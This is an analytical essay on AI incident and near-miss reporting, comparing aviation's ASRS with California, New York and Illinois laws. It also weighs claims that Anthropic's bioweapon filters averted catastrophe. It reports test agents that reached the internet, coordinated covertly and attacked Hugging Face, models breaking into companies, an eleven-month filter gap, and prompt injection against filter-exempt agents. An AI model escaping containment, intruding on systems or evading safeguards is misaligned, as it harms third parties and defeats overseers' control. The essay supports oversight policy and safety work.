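The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, had started planning guidance on AI incidents in May. Its first proposed workstream would update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems. That would be of limited help with the Hugging Face break-in, where AI agents were the attackers. But NIST also listed malfunctions such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, goes further by proposing a mandatory federal repository of incidents, with a separate channel for engineers to report failures anonymously.

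A federal reporting rule could also replace the state ones. All three state laws allow developers to comply by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equally strict. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California and Illinois might receive nothing.

### Proposals to include near misses

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, technology researcher Kris Shrishak proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI that, like the ASRS, would be voluntary, confidential and free of punishment. Shrishak proposed it mainly because existing collections of AI incidents relied on news stories, which usually appear only after someone has been harmed. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also drew on reporting systems in other industries and noted that the United States had no concerted policy for documenting AI incidents.

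*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and argues for mandatory reporting of incidents that occur after a model is deployed. Excluding earlier incidents now looks like a mistake, because the most serious break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, addresses this gap. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, government evaluators and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The table pairs each of the paper's seven recommendations with a 2026 event to which it could have applied.

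| Recommendation | Event |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An OpenAI agent reached the internet in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Anthropic's and Google's models broke into companies during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI limited what METR could investigate |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developers | Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test |
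| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI staff erased the agents' messages while rebuilding a software store |
| Test "safe harbours", or legal protection for early and candid reports | Google told the public about its incidents only when a newspaper asked for comment |
| Require developers to plan and make repairs, and share lessons | The same contractor's security problems affected Anthropic and Google |

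The first two recommendations would make the biggest difference, because without them the others would rarely apply to a near miss in a company's own tests. But a duty to report works only if the people who must file reports recognise the event as a near miss. OpenAI's managers restarted the tests in July without knowing what the agents' messages meant, so they might not have reported the messages even if they had been required to report near misses.

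In August, OpenAI asked for a stricter law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind because of the hack, but large companies can also afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. OpenAI's response to a proposed requirement to report near misses during testing would be a good test of its motives, since it would have had several to report.

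An opinion article in Independent Australia proposed that Australia's AI Safety Institute run a near-miss register. The institute would publish recurring lessons and warn regulators when the same problem appeared in several sectors.

### How well the aviation model fits

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that designers of such a system have to make. The ASRS and SB 53 differ on almost all of them.

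| Design choice | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find hazards | Inform the government of serious AI risks |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly individuals, to NASA | Developers or the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of event | Almost any hazard in aviation | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
| How much harm must occur | None | Death, injury or catastrophic damage, except for some deception |
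| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Officials leave names out of the yearly summary |
| What happens next | NASA sends alerts to those who can fix the hazard | Officials review reports and may pass them to other parts of government |

Pilots who report to NASA can stay anonymous because there are many thousands of them. Few companies build frontier models, so a description of an incident would often reveal which company was involved. Nuclear power is a closer match in this respect, because NRC analysts know which plant each event report comes from and can follow up on the serious ones. An AI regulator could do the same if it limited mandatory reports to serious near misses.

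AI companies are also direct rivals, which gives them a reason to keep useful lessons to themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but it is unclear how much they have used the agreement. They do share some hazards, as United and TWA did when both flew into Dulles. Anthropic and Google, for example, both hired Irregular to test their models.

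The AI laws require companies to report, whereas pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. A company can search millions of transcripts and find events that no employee noticed, but its managers and lawyers may hold up the report. If the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May had been able to write to an outside body, someone there might have recognised the danger.

Illinois protects whistleblowers who assess or manage catastrophic risks, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public or that the company has broken the law. California also protects whistleblowers, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists as a difference from New York's law. An engineer who sees something odd in a log may not know whether it meets a standard like Illinois's, so a near-miss channel would need a lower one.

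The choice of recipient is a bigger problem for voluntary reporting. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report and is the only official who can sue a developer for breaking the law. Combining these roles is reasonable for mandatory reports of serious harm, but developers are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to the person who might sue them. Pilots distrusted the FAA's programme in 1975 for a similar reason. NIST can't fine companies, so its position would be closer to NASA's.

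Legal protection is also harder to justify for companies than for pilots. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may die in the crash, so the FAA can waive a fine without removing the main reason to fly carefully. An AI company that attacks someone else's computers faces much less danger, so a waiver could encourage it to take more risks. A regulator could instead promise not to use the report as evidence but remain free to act on facts from other sources, as the FAA already does with pilots.

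In aviation, minimum altitudes and separation distances give investigators something to measure, although the United States still had no standard definition of a close encounter in 2025. The 2025 design framework found no agreed definition of an AI incident and adopted one that includes near misses. A regulator could avoid estimating how bad each event might have become by listing actions that a model should never take without permission, such as these:

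- Connecting to a network outside its test environment.
- Using someone else's password.
- Altering its own logs.
- Continuing after an order to stop.

Developers can look for all of these in their records. The list would miss new kinds of danger, so there should also be a voluntary channel for reporting events that aren't on it.

A report on an AI model's escape may describe a software flaw that criminals could use, so sharing it widely is riskier than NASA telling every pilot about an incorrect chart. The state laws avoid this risk by keeping individual reports confidential, but other developers then don't learn from them. An agency could send the technical details to developers with the same weakness and publish a shorter account after they fix it.

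### Objections and replies

Regulators could receive too many reports. Anthropic's largest search of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found four serious incidents. If the law required a report for every flag, the regulator would receive more than two million reports for each serious incident. It would be more useful to require an individual report only when the developer has confirmed that a model took one of the listed actions. The developer could report totals for everything else, along with the number of transcripts it searched.

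Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that this did not mean the others had none. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports takes on legal risks that a silent one avoids. A mandatory system reduces that disadvantage because companies can also be penalized for not reporting. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the largest AI companies, so publicity may deter them more than the penalty.

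If reporting brings legal protection, companies may file reports mainly to obtain it, as some airline pilots apparently did in the 1970s. Limits like the FAA's could address this by excluding crimes, actual harm and late reports, and by removing protection from a developer that allows the same failure to happen again. Checking whether companies carry out their repairs, as GovAI proposes, would help a regulator enforce the last condition.

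A company may also want to publicize a near miss because it shows that the company's model was clever enough to escape or that its staff were alert enough to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that, at a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI employees revealed more about the Hugging Face hack, including how the models had worked together through message boards. The talk gave the public useful information, but OpenAI's staff chose what to include. A standard form would make selective accounts easier to spot, especially if outside investigators could compare the completed form with the original records.

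Opponents of AI companies can use near misses selectively too. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the hack had proved critics of an earlier bill wrong. That bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The hack does refute the claim that such risks were science fiction, but it does not show whether SB 1047 would have prevented it. A yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July.

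### What could change now

Developers could adopt several of these measures without a new law. They could keep their logs after a suspicious event, search them for the listed actions, and warn other companies that use the same contractor or software. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center already has a confidential channel for reports under SB 53, and California could invite developers to use it for near misses too.

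Changing the threshold for mandatory reporting will be harder. SB 53's yearly review of definitions covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as a critical safety incident, although a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The annual reports in New York and Illinois can recommend wider changes, but the first are not due until 2028 and 2029.

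If California had required a report within 72 hours whenever a model reached the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' access by early June. State officials would then have had about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face to ask the company what it was doing about the access.

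## Claims that AI safeguards prevented a catastrophe

OpenAI's agents gave warning signs in May 2026, and the attack that followed in July left records that investigators could examine. AI developers also maintain safeguards against disasters that have never happened. For example, they use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a conversation and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025.

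If nobody uses AI to carry out a biological attack, a developer could say that its filters prevented one. Anthropic has made a weaker claim, that the risk is low with its filters in place. Its first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons.

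### Five premises

The stronger claim, that a filter averted a particular catastrophe, is true only if all of these premises hold:

- Someone who intended mass harm asked the model for help.
- The model's answer would have helped materially.
- The person had no adequate substitute.
- The person would have completed all the remaining steps.
- The filter made the difference, and not some other safeguard.

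If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim has a 33% chance of being true. If each has a 50% chance, the claim has a 3% chance. Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise.

| Premise | Evidence that could bear on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Police and intelligence findings, the person's other messages | Researchers and testers ask similar questions |
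| Material help | Randomised trials with and without AI | Models improve before the results appear |
| No substitute | The same trials with other models and sources | New models keep appearing |
| Remaining steps | Past attempts, laboratory trials | Past attempts are few |
| The filter's own effect | The same requests with the filter on and off | Attackers may try things that testers don't |

Defenders of filters can argue that a filter is worth running even if nobody can name a catastrophe it stopped. Some officials defended the NSA's phone records in a similar way, comparing them to fire insurance. The argument is stronger for AI filters because a pandemic could do far more damage than a bombing. But it only supports having the filter, and a company that claims its filter prevented a catastrophe still has to establish the five premises.

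### Intent, substitutes and the filter's own effect

The best public evidence of intent concerns governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, in which the agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states can employ specialists, whereas the February rating concerned individuals and small groups with few resources. The hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons are more like those individuals and small groups, but nobody has established how many of them meant harm.

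Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A company's records may therefore contain many alarming requests from harmless people but few from the attackers it most needs to stop.

Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Only the added risk is relevant to what Claude's filter has averted by itself. If a rival offers an equally capable model without a filter, Claude's filter may avert almost nothing. But if every developer reasons this way, none will have a filter, so each filter can still be a necessary part of a shared defence. A filter may also delay an attacker until a comparable unfiltered model appears, which gives the police more time to notice.

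Developers can test the filter's own effect more directly than the other premises. Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 700 because of its training, and the filter stops 285 of the other 300. The filter accounts for only 285 of the 985 requests that the whole system stopped.

Such tests can miss ways around the filter. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better than Anthropic's other testers at finding new ways to defeat the company's filters. The blogger also suspects that a person who claims to have beaten the filters may instead have found a route where they do not run. A few contractors found such a route in the spring of 2026, when they exploited a flaw at a data-labelling company and obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview,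 then one of the most capable, with no biological filter. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

### What a trial with novices found

Hands-on studies of uplift in biology had been rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

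The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial measured help that a filter could have removed. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

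Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI making no difference, but also with AI more than doubling the success rate. At such low rates, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

Participants with AI did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the study that AI was helping them. The models often gave wrong information for one of the harder tasks.

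After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This ratio also gives the most that a filter could have achieved:

**share of successes due to AI = 1 − 1 ÷ ratio**

At a ratio of 1.42, AI accounts for about 30% of the successes among people who use it. A perfect filter would have prevented that 30%, and the rest would have happened anyway. The share is 62% at a ratio of 2.62 and zero at a ratio of 1 or below.

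The trial may overstate what an attacker could do, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory. It may also understate the risk, since a real group could work for longer, share skills and ask experts. An average can also hide the most important cases. thezvi argues that a general 1.42-fold speed-up is much less worrying than AI that lets a few people do something they could not otherwise do at all.

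### Evidence on newer models

Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and the evidence on the newer ones depends more on expert judgement. In its report on the tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

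*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold for novel weapons but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times more resources than the model, so the model's score may have been too low.

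Other tests measure knowledge more than ability. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied people instead of models alone. Ten participants without a scientific background answered questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks. A study like this can show whether AI helps novices find and use information, but not whether they could do the laboratory work.

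Researchers should repeat uplift studies whenever models improve substantially. A 2025 result is a fair basis for judging what filters averted that year, but a poor one for deciding whether to remove them from a model released in late 2026.

### The remaining steps

Even in a supplied laboratory, more than nine in ten participants in the trial failed to complete the core tasks. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, avoid discovery and use the weapon. Most blocked requests, even from people who meant harm, would probably not have led to a catastrophe.

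Anthropic has published rough probabilities for novel weapons made by well-resourced groups. As thezvi reports them, each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives a 1 in 200,000 chance for each attacker, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten potential attackers, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches Anthropic's overall range.

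The blogger thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance that someone would release a weapon by accident. The high end of Anthropic's range is 400 times the low end, and any estimate of the harm a filter prevented would be at least as uncertain.

The filter could still be justified. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion and a filter removes a tenth of the risk, the expected benefit is about $10 million a year at the bottom of Anthropic's range and $4 billion a year at the top. A company could use either estimate to defend the filter if the benefit outweighed the filter's expense and the loss of the legitimate research it blocks, but neither estimate is evidence that anyone was about to attack.

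### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's second *Risk Report*, from August 2026, disclosed that the company's biological filters had accidentally not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. The accident created a large group of people who had used the models without the filters, which evaluators of this safeguard rarely have.

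The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so no reviewer received a warning.

Anthropic had always exempted some customers from its filters. In May 2025 it said that it vetted these users manually and checked that their organisations were legitimate. But it left the vetting of the contractors to outside vendors, many of which did not screen well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to block.

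To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything human users wrote during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

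Setting aside the red-teaming transcripts was reasonable, since red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. But Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have provided the access. If one of the 378 transcripts came from such a person, a random sample of 30 had an 8% chance of including it. A reviewer who saw it might not have noticed anything wrong, because an attacker can ask the same questions as a legitimate red-teamer.

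Anthropic's February report rated the risk "very low" without considering the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. When the report was published, about 50,000 people had access without filters. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk to "low" and said that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

### What zero cases can rule out

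Suppose the 50,000 contractors were a random sample of AI users, and Anthropic would have recognised every attempt to cause mass harm. If a share *p* of users would make such an attempt, the chance of finding none among the contractors is (1 − *p*)<sup>50,000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

By the statistical rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. Among a billion users, a rate of 6 in 100,000 would be 60,000 people. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the contractors' record alone does not rule out 60,000.

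| Users who would attempt mass harm | Number in a billion | Chance of finding none among 50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 10 | 99.95% |

Finding no cases is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. It hardly helps to distinguish a world with 1,000 such people from one with ten, though that difference could matter a great deal if a single attacker can start a pandemic. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, Anthropic would need to find no cases among 3 million people, and to rule out a rate above 1 in 100 million, it would need to find none among 300 million.

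Using the 133 million exchanges as *n* would be a mistake because exchanges by the same person are not independent. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and someone with no wish to cause harm can add thousands of harmless exchanges that provide no information about other people. Counting every exchange would give a much more reassuring upper limit, about 2 in 100 million, but that figure would not be valid.

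The assumption of random sampling is also doubtful. The contractors were at work, on a platform that exists to collect their conversations, so they had good reason not to reveal a crime. The gap was not public, so people who wanted unfiltered answers had no special reason to apply for the job. Attackers were therefore probably rarer among the contractors than they would be among users of a public service known to have no filters. Vendors' weak screening would have raised the share of attackers, but probably not by enough to make the group representative.

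Detection was also imperfect. If the scan and the reviewers would have recognised only half of the attempts, the upper limit doubles to 12 in 100,000, or 120,000 people in a billion. Anthropic's first search for its hacking incidents missed one of them. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because work on a biological weapon may not produce any single request that looks harmful. A scan that flags individual transcripts could therefore miss a project spread over many innocent-looking ones.

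Anthropic could use the red-teaming transcripts to estimate how many dangerous requests the scan misses, since it knows which contractors had instructions to make them. If 500 of those contractors' transcripts contained such requests and the scan flagged 378, it caught about 76%. The rate might be lower for people trying to hide their purpose, but this estimate would be better than assuming the scan catches everything.

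### Little danger, or too little evidence

Sceptics can fairly point out that the absence of the filters caused no known harm. Anthropic ran its models without them for eleven months, for a group the size of a town, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which also used models without filters, found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete the core tasks. If attacks with AI were easy and many people wanted to carry them out, there should be more signs of them.

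This evidence supports the view that filters prevented few attacks by novices in 2025, but it is much weaker support for a forecast. For most of the gap, Anthropic's best models were considerably weaker than Mythos Preview, which thezvi describes as a jump of several release cycles. People who intend mass harm may also be so rare that we should expect none among the 50,000 contractors. If 500 people in a billion would try to get such help from an AI, the expected number among the contractors is 0.025. Finding none would then be almost certain, even if the filters were protecting the public from the 500.

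Defenders of the filters have the better argument about the future, but the gap doesn't show that the filters have prevented anything. The lack of attacks by the general public isn't evidence of success either, because sceptics would expect the same result if the danger was always small.

Anthropic says that its filters are important, but also that their absence for eleven months very probably did no harm. Both can be true if the contractors were unusually safe, or if using AI to make a weapon takes weeks of repeated help. Anthropic relies partly on the second explanation, and the long, difficult tasks in the trial make it plausible. But thezvi points out that someone stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. Short conversations are therefore less reassuring about skilled attackers than about beginners, who would need help at many points.

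The blogger still thinks Anthropic's rating of the biological risk, low but not negligible, is reasonable for now. The site rud.is puts more weight on the failure itself and argues that an eleven-month gap that also disabled its own logging is serious regardless of the outcome. These judgements are compatible, because the outcome depended on who the contractors were. The gap was a near miss of unknown severity, like the answers ChatGPT gave before OpenAI suspended the accounts.

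Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying that its models are safe and its safeguards work. But the disclosure exposed a serious mistake and led the company to raise its estimate of the risk in February. That makes the account of the failure more credible, since a company gains little by inventing one. The conclusion that no harm resulted deserves more scrutiny because it serves the company's interest.

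### Making the claims easier to check

Some uncertainty will remain whatever companies do. They can't observe intent directly, and no filter will ever avert enough pandemics for anyone to measure its effect by counting them. Companies also have good reason to keep some details secret, because a description of what a filter misses could help an attacker. But they could still give outsiders much better evidence about their filters' effects.

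Before scanning the contractors' transcripts, Anthropic could have written down how many serious cases it expected to find if the filters were important, and what would count as one. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before seeing the results, so readers know that the main test found no significant difference and that the 1.42 was calculated later. Risk thresholds should also be fixed in advance. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, but a passing result is less convincing when a company changes the test as its models approach the limit.

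The scan was possible only because Anthropic still had the contractors' transcripts. If it had kept them for 30 days, it could have examined only the last month of an eleven-month gap. Longer storage creates privacy risks. A company could limit them by keeping ordinary conversations briefly and flagged ones for longer under strict access rules, but that would not have worked here because the same setting stopped the flags. A daily test that sent a known forbidden request through every route to Anthropic's models would have helped more, since it could have shown in May 2025 that the filter was not running on this route.

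A developer could phase in a stricter biological filter, as The Gambia phased in hepatitis B vaccine, and compare how often users with and without it obtain prohibited help, give up, or return with a disguised request. This would avoid removing an existing filter from a random group of users, which a developer should not do just to see what happens. The developer could also have the model answer a blocked request without showing the user the answer, then ask experts how useful it would have been. This would test whether the filter had withheld material help from real users, though not what those users would have done next.

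Companies can also look for common, less serious misuse of the same weakness. For example, attackers could hide malicious instructions in documents or web pages to try to take over AI agents that are exempt from the filters. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with biological weapons this way. One of its reasons, which rud.is finds the most interesting, is that criminals could make money by using hijacked agents for ordinary work, yet no significant scheme of this kind seems to have succeeded. This evidence is indirect, but ordinary theft happens often enough to study.

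Outsiders should be able to see the evidence for these claims. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can require an outside review of the company's risk reports, did not request one for the August report. An earlier review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. It found that the report under review did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published its original review alongside a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed after the criticism.

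Outside reviewers now have closer access to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

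None of the four specialises mainly in biological weapons, so companies would also need reviewers who do. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends giving these reviewers all the non-public data behind a company's conclusion and letting them ask follow-up questions. It cites as an example a review of a recent Anthropic risk report by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The paper found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the biological and chemical risks of Mythos 5.1 before release, although the company had done so for other risks.

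Reviewers with this access could read all 378 red-teaming transcripts from the filter gap and compare them with each contractor's instructions. They could look for contractors who kept asking about a dangerous subject after completing the assigned work, or who returned to it over several weeks. But they could not tell whether a contractor who followed the instructions exactly had also copied the answers for another purpose.
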